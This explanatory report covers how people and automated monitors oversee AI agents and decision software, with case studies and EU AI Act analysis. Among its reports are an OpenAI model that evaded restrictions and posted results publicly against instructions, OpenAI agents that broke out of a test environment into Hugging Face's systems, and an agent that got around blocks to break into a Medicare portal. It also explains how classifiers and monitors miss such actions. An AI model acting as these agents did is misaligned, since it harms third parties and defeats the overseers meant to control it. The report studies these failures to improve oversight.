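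| Actions tested | Error measured | Quick judgement only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 by agents working for Anthropic staff | False flags | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 in which an agent had really overstepped its instructions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant to everyday use, but it comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The test therefore leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed, which a classifier may also find harder to recognise.

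In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. For instance, a user might ask an agent to tidy up a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says that auto mode should not replace careful human review of critical systems. In August, the company nevertheless made auto mode the default on several paid plans, based mainly on a comparison with how typical users respond to prompts.

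Results from actual use also favour the classifier. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety software had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is less conclusive because Anthropic did not assign users to the modes at random, people who choose auto mode may do different work, and a language model graded the harm.

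An outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages and other material could take over an agent. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against the same models without auto mode, so the test provides little evidence of how much auto mode's classifier helped.

### How supervision changes with experience

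Users had begun to give up manual approval before auto mode existed. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

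Anthropic interprets this as users shifting from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the reasons people gave for interrupting have little to do with safety. When Anthropic had Claude sort the interruptions by reason, the most common was to supply missing information or corrections (32%), followed by the agent being slow or doing too much (17%). A user who is good at noticing an agent's misunderstandings may still overlook a dangerous command. The people who reach 750 sessions may also have worked differently from the beginning, since those who disliked the agent probably left.

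The same study looked at almost a million tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a person involved in some way and only 0.8% as irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 calls. A person was involved in 67% of tool calls on complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest ones, perhaps because it is impractical to approve each step of a long task.

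Agents can also start a review by asking a question. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Such questions can help when the agent detects that an instruction is vague, but they offer no protection when it confidently misreads one.

### How experienced developers oversee agents

Usage data cannot show what people look at before they approve something. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 software developers about this in July and August 2025. All used agents for work at least weekly, and 13 had seven or more years of programming experience. Twelve worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did, partly because developers elsewhere were reluctant to discuss confidential work. Each interview lasted about an hour, and the researchers grouped the answers into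 themes.

Interviews with developers revealed four kinds of oversight. Before giving an agent a task, developers set limits, for example by listing things it must never delete. They then planned the work with the agent and divided it into small pieces that they could test separately. They rarely watched the agent while it worked. They talked most about reviewing the result. The interviewers had asked about the work before, during and after the agent's run, so this sequence partly reflects their questions.

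Developers found the review hard because they had not written the code. One spent a long time trying to change a font size in a program an agent had written. Whenever an agent corrected a mistake, developers had to read everything again in case the agent had changed something else. Some still reviewed the code thoroughly, and one said, "I approve every single line." Others let agents work almost unsupervised on prototypes, where a mistake would matter less.

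Many people reviewed the agent's plan instead of its code, assuming the agent had followed the plan. This saves time and can catch a bad design early, but approving a plan doesn't show that the agent followed it. At the benefits agency, a caseworker might approve a plan to "check the claimant's income" and never learn that the agent had checked the income of someone else with the same name.

They also accepted code because it passed its tests. Several developers pointed out that this check is only as good as the tests, and one wanted people to take full responsibility for the tests. If an agent writes both the code and the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into both.

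Another shortcut was to skim the agent's output or its summary for anything odd. Developers also tended to trust an agent on subjects they didn't know. One released a feature in a programming language he had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and thinking it looked legitimate. Another developer felt more confident when two agents gave similar answers, although different models often make the same mistakes.

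Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary because there is more output than anyone can read. They did not measure how many errors the shortcuts let through, and people may describe their own habits inaccurately. Their participants gave agents fairly small tasks, so watching an agent work may matter more now that agents can run for hours.

### Monitoring inside OpenAI and Anthropic

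AI companies use their own agents internally, often before anyone else can. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that could work on a problem for very long periods. During limited internal use, the model sometimes worked around restrictions that had made earlier models stop. In one case, it published results on a public website although its user had told it to post them only on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already seen the method and used it in their own submissions.

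OpenAI suspended access to the model. Before restoring limited access, the company built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions. If the sequence suggests that the model is evading a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who inspects the record and decides whether to continue.

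To test the monitor, OpenAI reran a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved. It says the new safeguards caught considerably more misbehaviour than before and everything they missed was low severity. OpenAI gives no numbers, and the model may not have repeated its earlier behaviour in the reruns. The "low severity" label is also debatable, because one of the missed actions was a command that would have shut down every process the model was allowed to stop, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

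In the weeks after restoring access, OpenAI observed no serious evasion of the safeguards. This is encouraging, but if a monitor misses an evasion, people may not notice it either.

Auto mode is the default for Anthropic employees using Claude Code, and the company keeps a log of incidents in which agents misbehaved. The two companies' published accounts compare as follows.

| | OpenAI's long-running model | Anthropic's internal use of Claude Code |
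|---|---|---|
| Record | The session's actions, which the user can inspect | Tool calls, and a log of incidents |
| What the automated auditor examines | The whole sequence of actions | Each action that fixed rules have not already allowed |
| What it can do | Pause the session | Block the action |
| What reaches a person | An alert when the monitor pauses a session | The agent's questions, and approvals after repeated blocks |
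| Timing | During the session; no human response time given | Before the action; no human response time given |
| Self-reported counts | None for sessions, alerts or misses | About 40 false flags in 10,000 actions; about 9 misses in 52 |

Anthropic gives three examples of actions the classifier stopped internally, including an attempt to publish a report on a public site after an upload to an internal drive failed. The company chose these examples, so they show that the classifier can prevent real harm but not how often it does.

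A monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions should be better at detecting harm that builds up over several steps, while one that checks each action can stop a single destructive command before it runs. An organisation could use both. In OpenAI's arrangement, the alert goes to the employee who wants the task finished. That person understands the task best but has a reason to dismiss the alert, so a second reviewer should see a sample of the sessions that employees allowed to continue.

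### Whether overseeing agents erodes the skills it needs

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight of agents undermines itself. In their account, users have to pursue their own goals while checking a fast stream of plans, tool calls and results. This is more than people can follow closely, so they approve without much thought. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep them in practice. As their skills decline, they rely more on shortcuts and become less able to step in. Developers may then train new agents on these careless approvals, which teaches the agents to produce work that is easy to approve.

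The argument builds on what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. Operators get less practice as an automated system does more, but they still have to take over when it fails, which is when the work is hardest.

The first step has good support. Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands, and the developers in the interviews described more output than they could read. But these findings do not show that anybody had lost a skill. The testers were already missing about 83% of the dangerous commands early in their sessions. A tired reviewer may also recover with rest, without the practice needed to regain a lost skill.

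Evidence for the loss of skill is weaker. The paper cites the colonoscopy study, in which doctors working without AI found fewer precancerous growths after a period of routine AI use than before it, but that study could not rule out other causes. It also cites early evidence of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. That reduction may only reflect that they did less of the writing, and it does not measure how well they could spot errors. Neither study tested people who supervised an agent.

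The argument that "oversight degrades the overseer" may not apply to a caseworker who supervises an agent but still decides some claims herself. The radiologists in the Swedish screening trial read every scan, so they kept practising the skill they needed to judge the software. A caseworker who only approves an agent's work gets no such practice. The risk seems to come from giving up the underlying work, and an organisation can have its supervisors keep doing some of it.

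The paper draws on interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues to support its claim that reliance on shortcuts is growing. Passi co-wrote both works, so the interviews are not entirely independent support. They also took place at one point in time, so they cannot show whether anyone's judgement had declined. Some developers used shortcuts because they had too much to read, which could happen even if their skills were intact.

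The last step, in which careless approvals shape new agents, is a hypothesis. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred models that agreed with them and in which agents concealed their failures. These findings make the loop plausible, but the paper presents no case in which approvals from tired reviewers made an agent harder to oversee.

### Remedies

The paper proposes many remedies and recommends combining them, but it does not test the combination. The case for each remedy is different.

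Planting known errors in an agent's work has the strongest case, because it measures whether reviewers catch them. Airports similarly insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans of luggage. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that reviewers who miss an error should take a break, change tasks or be retrained. Anthropic's study shows that a company can safely plant errors in approval prompts by changing only the text that the user sees.

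Breaks and shorter shifts should reduce fatigue, but they cannot make approval prompts a strong safeguard. Even if every tester had stayed as alert as at the start of a session, they would have stopped only about 17% of the dangerous commands.

Asking reviewers to make fewer decisions looks more promising. An agent could finish a logical unit of work and present all its changes together, or ask for approval only before consequential actions. This would give the reviewer more context and more time. For example, the benefits agent could look up records freely but would need a caseworker's approval before sending anything outside the agency. Batch review suits only reversible actions, because the reviewer sees the batch after the agent has acted.

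Regular work without AI is the most direct remedy for loss of skill, but it takes time, and nobody yet knows how much is enough. The benefits agency could have caseworkers decide one claim in 20 without AI. At five minutes each, the 5,000 unaided decisions in every 100,000 claims would take about 417 hours. The agency could randomly assign teams different shares of unaided claims and use planted errors to test whether the practice made a difference.

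Organisations could also watch for warning signs, such as reviews getting faster while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that people may adapt to whatever an employer measures. Faster reviews may also mean a caseworker has become better at the job.

Finally, they recommend that whoever approves an agent's work should not benefit from its approval. This is hard to arrange in everyday programming, where the developer who gave the agent its task usually also approves its actions. It is easier at a benefits agency, where one caseworker can run the agent and another can check its work.

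### Objections

One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they happen. The difference is real, but people seem to be adapting, since experienced Claude Code users approve actions less often and interrupt the agent more often. It is not known whether they also prevent more harm.

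Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. The paper partly agrees, but points out that explanations can mislead people and that no screen design can fix an unreasonable workload. This reply is less convincing against tools that approve actions in place of a person. The paper accepts automated checks for matters that need no judgement, yet Anthropic's classifier, which judges whether a user has consented to an action, far outperformed the testers. For routine commands, an organisation may do better to replace the human approver than to support one. People would then have more time to review plans, irreversible actions and samples of what the classifier allowed.

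Mitchell and colleagues argue that organisations have to oversee the agents they use now. The most optimistic objection is that agents will become so reliable that they no longer need oversight, but Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on progress nobody has yet demonstrated. OpenAI's experience supports them. Its long-running model misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured, and OpenAI discovered this because it had limited the model's use and was monitoring it.

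## Documented failures of automated checks with human review

OpenAI caught its long-running model evading restrictions and suspended access to it. In other cases, software gave or could have given a warning, but people failed to prevent the harm.

For a warning to prevent harm, software must detect the problem and send a signal to someone responsible for handling it. That person must notice the signal and have enough information to interpret it and the authority to act. If harm has already happened, someone must report it to the people who can limit the damage. Automated checks with human review can fail at any of these steps.

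The six cases below come from share trading, welfare, health insurance and AI development. The software ranges from fixed rules to AI agents, so the cases are better evidence of how organisations handle warnings than of how well a modern automated auditor detects errors.

### Knight Capital's 97 emails

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, a program that divides customers' orders and sends them to exchanges, sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) reconstructed the events in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight agreed to pay $12 million, according to an SEC press release (2013), and settled without admitting or denying the findings.

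A few days earlier, a technician had installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. That server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight had moved the function that stopped Power Peg once it had filled an order, and nobody had tested the program since. The new code reused a setting that had once switched Power Peg on. When customers' orders arrived with that setting, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which kept trading without limit.

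Knight's software had detected a symptom of the mistake before trading opened. Between 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

Anyone at Knight who had opened one of the emails would have learned that the router was calling a program the firm no longer used. They would not have learned that the router was about to flood the market with orders, but they would have had up to 89 minutes to investigate. The SEC concluded that Knight could have prevented the losses by monitoring the emails.

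After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large number of shares building up in one account. Their main monitoring tool raised no alerts and did not display account limits, so they had to know already that this account's limit was $2 million. The tool also fell behind when trading was heavy. It was not connected to the router, so exceeding a limit did not stop the orders.

Knight also had no guidance for its staff on when to disconnect a faulty system. Its technology team tried to find the cause while the router was still trading. At one point they made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which caused those servers to start running Power Peg too.

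Losses built up too quickly for a person to be a good last safeguard. Even someone who understood the problem within five minutes would have acted after roughly $50 million of losses, assuming they built up evenly. A rule that compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it could have stopped the trading much sooner, but the SEC noted that Knight had no such check. The SEC also said that a second technician's check of the installation could have prevented the event.

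Knight's earlier reviews had missed these gaps. The compliance department had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, another Knight system had traded on leftover test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders. In the annual certificate, Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" for complying with the SEC's rule, not that its controls complied. He had not noticed this drafting error.

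### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used software called MiDAS to identify people who had obtained unemployment benefits dishonestly. Government Technology reports that the software decided cases without human backup from October 2013 to August 2015, including some dating back to 2007. In these cases, the software's flag served as the decision and did not go to a caseworker.

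Northern Express (2025) describes a claimant whose part-time job paid her every two weeks. The agency required weekly figures, so she halved each payment. Her employer had reported her actual weekly earnings, which did not match her figures, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name and learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

According to testimony published by the Maryland General Assembly, the penalty was 400% of the amount supposedly obtained by fraud, and the state could collect it from people's wages and tax refunds.

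The agency later reviewed its fraud findings. A Guardian report in the AI Incident Database gives the result for cases that MiDAS decided alone, and *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes the agency's progress on the other cases.

| | Decided by software alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 22,427 | 14,454 |
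| Findings that were wrong or overturned | 93% | 47.5% |

The second column shows interim results, because the agency had reviewed only about half of the 28,000 findings in that group. The figures for automatic decisions vary between sources. According to the testimony in Maryland, 85% of 40,195 automatic findings were wrong.

The error rate was about half as high in cases with human involvement, but that involvement may not explain the difference. Cases were not randomly assigned to the two groups, and staff may have received those with stronger evidence of fraud. "Some level of staff involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a small clerical step.

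Both columns also leave out the accusations that staff dropped, so the published rates are compatible with very good human review or with none at all. Suppose staff received 1,000 suspected cases with the same error rate as the automatic ones, so that 930 were false. If staff confirmed all 70 true cases, they would have had to dismiss about 867 of the false ones, or 93% of the software's errors, for the remaining findings to be 47.5% wrong. But if only 47.5% of the cases they received were false, they could have confirmed every one and produced the same figure.

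In 72% of the reversals, the reason was that the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a three-month period. For example, someone might earn $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, lose the job, and truthfully report no income for the next eight weeks. Averaging assigns $500 to every week, so all eight reports look false.

Staff played some part in about 4,950 wrongful findings. A caseworker who looked only at the averaged figure would see the same apparent fraud that the software flagged. Asking the employer for weekly pay records would have exposed the error. These misses are correlated because the caseworker and the software relied on the same bad data.

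The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015 and left the decisions to trained staff. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) estimates that the system wrongly accused about 40,000 people, and reports that those who sued were to receive a $20 million settlement after waiting nearly nine years.

### Dutch childcare benefits

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a statistical model to score applications for childcare benefit by their risk of being wrong, and an official reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International found in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

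Seeing only the score, and not the reasons for it, made the review much harder for officials. If an official knew that a family's score was high because it had claimed unusually long hours of childcare, she could compare the claim with the nursery's invoices. Without that reason, she had to search the whole file for a possible explanation. She might then take a missing signature as confirmation that the model was right, even if it had nothing to do with the score.

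The reviewing official was not shown the model's reasons, so she could not know that nationality had contributed to its result. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the tax authority had used applicants' nationality in the model and that this was discriminatory. An alert official who had seen nationality listed among the reasons could have objected, though experiments on explanations give no assurance that most officials would have.

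Better information alone would not have been enough, because officials had little room to reduce a debt they thought unfair. They often demanded that parents repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, since the authority believed the law required it. In December 2020, the parliamentary committee that investigated the scandal called the parents' treatment an unprecedented injustice and blamed parliament and the courts as well as the government. The government resigned the following month.

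Many of the affected parents came under suspicion through routes other than the model, such as fraud investigations into childcare agencies, so the number of families harmed in the scandal does not measure the model's errors.

### Cigna's claim reviews

Cigna, an American health insurer, used a system called PxDx to check whether the tests and treatments on a medical bill were on Cigna's list for the patient's diagnosis. If they were not, the system sent the claim to a company doctor to sign the denial.

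In 2023, ProPublica alleged, citing internal documents, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the patients' files.

At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. Some of the reviews may have been careful, but if a proper review takes two minutes, doctors could have given one to at most 1% of the claims.

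Cigna disputes this account. It says PxDx uses simple sorting technology, not AI, to speed up payment for routine procedures. Cigna also points out that the review happens after treatment, so a denial does not stop anyone from getting care. The patient may still have to pay the bill.

Cigna customers sued the company in a federal court in California in July 2023 (*Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*). In March 2025, the judge dismissed some of their claims and allowed others to proceed. At that stage, a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would support a legal claim, so the judge did not decide whether doctors took 1.2 seconds or signed without reading.

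An event log could largely settle the factual dispute if it recorded when a doctor opened each file and when she signed the denial. If the allegations are correct, the software sent the cases to qualified doctors, but they neither gave each case enough attention nor saw the information they needed to disagree, so the arrangement was universal approval in name only.

### The Hugging Face incident

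In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (ITPro, *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*, 2026). According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

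OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to connect it with its agents, and the victim had announced the attack first. OpenAI had records of what the agents had done, which the testing organisation METR later used to study their behaviour and reasoning. The main failure was that nobody recognised the attack from these records while it was happening. Logs cannot prevent harm if people read them only after an outsider complains, though they can still help an investigation.

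Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks and began searching its records for other harmful behaviour. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that this search found activity on several Australian government websites.

### The Medicare portal

One of these websites belonged to Services Australia, which runs Medicare, the public health insurance programme. OpenAI had asked an agent to research medical spending. When the agent could not get non-public data from another government body, it broke into a portal for Medicare statistics. The government and OpenAI have found no evidence that it obtained any patient's records.

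In November 2026, the minister responsible for Services Australia gave parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the incident. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the following dates (in Australian time) from them.

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent gains access to the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
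| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the weakness and take the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 92 |

The longest delay came before OpenAI knew anything about the breach, and the agency's own defences did not shorten it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had been blocked and had found a way around the blocks. Some automated control was therefore refusing its requests, but there is no sign that anyone at the agency learned of the refusals. Albanese said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

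OpenAI waited another 29 days before telling the agency. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary committee in October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had since learned that it was better to warn people before it had all of them. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* adds that Kwon agreed the breach might never have been discovered without OpenAI's email.

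OpenAI could have told the agency which portal its agent had entered and when, then followed with details. This short warning would not have required a full investigation, though there is some value in checking the facts, since a false alarm could make an agency shut down a useful service. Services Australia took the portal offline on the day it confirmed the weakness, so an earlier warning would probably have led to earlier protection. Until the portal went offline, someone else could have used the same weakness.

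No law set a deadline for notifying the victim. Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that notification was at their discretion.

When OpenAI did report the incident, it emailed the agency's inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public. The email arrived at 2:42 a.m. on a Thursday. Staff found it in a daily check at 2:12 p.m. on Friday, more than 35 hours later, and began to confirm the weakness on Monday. The email described what the agent had done and offered a briefing, so staff had good information once they opened it. Both sides contributed to the delay, since OpenAI chose a slow channel and the agency had no way to pick out urgent messages there.

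Services Australia rated the incident's impact "low". That was defensible if the rating measured harm to patients, but it did not reflect that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system and might have entered others. On 19 September, an adviser to the minister asked whether the agency had involved Australia's AI Safety Institute. The agency's chief information security officer replied that it had not, because staff had concentrated on verifying and repairing the weakness. An organisation that decides whom to tell based on the damage already done can fail to inform the people who need to judge the wider danger.

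Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests and that an alarm sounds if they use the internet in an unexpected way. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), he said this change allowed OpenAI to notify the state of New South Wales of another improper access within 48 hours. That is much faster than 29 days, but it is one example, chosen by the company, and it doesn't show how many incidents the alarm misses.

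OpenAI is also using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of records for past incidents, which is too much for a person to read. Kwon said that by October the company had found no further cases involving Australian websites. But models that resemble the agents may overlook some of the same misbehaviour, so finding no further cases is only weak evidence that there are none.

The Australian government commissioned a rapid review, whose scope included reporting thresholds and escalation routes under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Terms of Reference*. In November, the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), these include considering a deadline for companies to report AI safety incidents and exploring protection for those who disclose near misses. The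 government has not published the review's findings, so outsiders cannot tell which failure the reviewers considered most important or why the agency's systems missed the agent.

### Comparing the failed links

Most of these schemes failed in more than one place. The entries for Cigna are allegations that no court has upheld.

| Link | How it failed |
|---|---|
| Detection | Michigan: software mistook averaged wages for evidence of fraud. Hugging Face: OpenAI did not recognise the attack while it was under way. Medicare: nobody noticed the access for almost eight weeks. |
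| Routing | Knight: the emails went to a group of staff but not as alerts. Michigan: automatic findings reached no caseworker. Medicare: OpenAI's notice went to an inbox for public tips. |
| Attention | Knight: staff did not generally read the emails. Cigna (alleged): doctors spent about a second on each claim. |
| Information | Knight: the monitoring tool did not show account limits. Michigan: staff relied on misleading wage figures. Netherlands: officials did not know why a score was high. Cigna (alleged): doctors did not open patients' files. |
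| Authority | Knight: staff had no guidance on when to disconnect the router. Netherlands: officials had little room to reduce an unfair debt. |
| Reporting | Medicare: OpenAI waited 29 days to notify the agency, which then took nine more to inform the AI Safety Institute. |

Some of these classifications are debatable. Michigan's staff might have had access to weekly wages and failed to look, which would be a failure of attention. The distinction matters for the remedy because reviewers who have the wrong figures need a better screen rather than more time, and a better screen will not help those who have no time to read it.

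Several of the failures would have been easy to fix. Knight could have sent the emails to someone on duty, and Services Australia could have set up an urgent contact for AI companies. Giving Dutch officials the reasons for each score would have taken more work, because the model's designers would have had to make the reasons accurate and understandable.

The cases in the table cannot be used to estimate how often hybrid schemes fail or which link fails most often. They are known because the harm was large, the victims sued, journalists obtained documents or a government investigated. Schemes that prevent harm rarely attract an inquiry. If six schemes failed, the failure rate would be 0.6% if 1,000 organisations used similar schemes and 50% if only 12 did, and there is no way to tell from selected failures which figure is closer to the truth.

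Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows that Knight lost $460 million can pick out 97 emails and see what they meant, but the employees who received them had learned that such messages rarely needed a response. Before deciding that staff were careless, an investigator should find out how many similar messages they received on ordinary days.

### The moral crumple zone

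When a hybrid scheme fails, the person closest to the decision is often the easiest to blame. Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's comparison, a human operator who had only limited control takes the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

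One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly with confusing information. They made serious mistakes, but an account that mentions only those mistakes leaves out how the automation had shaped their task and how little practice it had given them for this situation.

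The Dutch officials were in a similar position if they had to justify a suspicion that nobody had explained to them. The SEC charged Knight rather than the technician who missed the eighth server, although he would have been an obvious person to blame. Its order dealt with the missing second check, the unread emails and the lack of any rule for disconnecting the router. This approach is fairer to the technician and more useful, because dismissing him would have left all three problems in place.

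The idea does not excuse everyone who works with an automated system. OpenAI's managers knew about the Medicare incident for about a month and could have sent a warning at any time, so they controlled the delay. Kwon accepted that the company should have acted sooner.

Responsibility is harder to assign in the case of Cigna's doctors. If the allegations are true, the doctors would bear some of it, because each could have refused to sign denials for files they had not read. How much would depend on whether Cigna expected them to work too fast to read the files, and on what happened to doctors who worked more slowly. To judge this, investigators would need to examine the doctors' targets, the information on their screens and the number of denials they had ever overturned, as well as their signatures.

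## Laws and voluntary commitments, and how far they are followed

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 specifies who must build the checks on an AI system, who must staff them and who must show that they work. Its duties for the riskiest systems do not apply yet.

### How the EU AI Act joins the checks

The Act's most detailed duties concern high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, and systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, education and public benefits, so the benefits agency's system would qualify. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) reports that the European Commission expected 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market to be high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the provider, who develops the system, and the deployer, who uses it.

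| Duty | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Logging | Builds in automatic recording of events | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it effectively | Assigns people who have the competence, training, authority and support |
| Quality management | Keeps written procedures for design, testing and incident reporting | Follows the provider's instructions for use |
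| Monitoring after release | Collects performance data throughout the system's life and reports serious incidents | Watches the system in use and tells the provider about risks |

Suppose a caseworker notices that the system misreads payslips from one employer. If the error puts people's rights at risk, the agency must tell the provider and the regulator and suspend its use of the system. The provider can search the logs to see how often the error occurs, and its quality management procedures should ensure that somebody corrects it. If the error counts as a serious incident, the provider generally must report it within 15 days.

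All this depends on what the log contains. The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Those logs must identify the people who verified each match. The Act does not expressly require a benefits system's log to show whether a caseworker opened the file. Most providers of systems for the listed purposes are also allowed to assess their own compliance, so no outside body has to check a system's design before an agency buys it.

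These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed them, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas, including benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then there can be no record of how well organisations comply with the oversight rules.

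### What Article 14 asks, and why it is hard to prove

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to "remain aware" of their possible tendency to rely on it too much, which it calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names no other bias, although reviewers can also be too reluctant to take a machine's advice.

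Laux and Ruschemeier argue that adding a warning to the manual is not enough to meet the duty, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and a provider cannot know whether it is effective without checking that the warning works. The ineffective warning in the Joint Research Centre's experiment supports their view.

The provider also controls only some of the causes. It designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the agency sets the workload and chooses and trains the staff. Article 26, which covers deployers, does not mention automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers must still address it, because a reviewer can hardly have the "necessary competence, training, and authority" if nobody has told her about a weakness that lawmakers considered important. This interpretation is plausible, but no court has ruled on it.

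Proving a breach would be harder still. If a caseworker approves one wrongful refusal, she may have trusted the software too much, or she may have read the file carefully and misjudged it. A court would usually need to see many decisions to tell which. An experiment re-enacting the agency's review could supply them, but Laux and Ruschemeier expect this to cost too much and take too long. They think expert testimony is the most practical evidence for now. A psychologist could examine the training material and the timestamps and testify that nobody can review a claim properly in four seconds.

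A court also needs to know what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier use an example from Langer and colleagues in which a provider calls its hiring software fair if each group's selection rate is at least 80% of the highest group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and the software selects four men and three women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which fails the test, but selecting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A reviewer might reasonably decide the process was fair. EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio, so the provider's 80% threshold would not bind her.

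The definition of high risk has a further gap, because a provider can decide for itself that a system on the list poses no significant risk. It might do so, for example, because the system only checks decisions that people have already made and is not meant to influence them without proper human review. An automated auditor that compares a caseworker's decisions with earlier ones might escape the high-risk rules this way. But a caseworker who sees the auditor's objection may change her decision without rereading the file. That is automation bias, and Article 14 would not apply to the system.

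Complying with the AI Act does not guarantee that a benefits agency also complies with the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the final decision depended decisively on the automated score, even though a person had the power to decide otherwise. A benefits agency could therefore train its caseworkers and warn them about automation bias, but still be making automated decisions under the regulation if they almost always sign what the system drafts.

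Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias. The standards could include a checklist of causes and remedies that psychologists keep up to date. Testing each oversight scheme by experiment might be the "gold standard", but Laux and Ruschemeier doubt that legislators will demand anything so expensive. Planting errors to see whether human overseers catch them would be cheaper. An agency that already runs such tests would have better evidence of effective oversight than one that has only staff training records.

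### Green's case against relying on oversight rules

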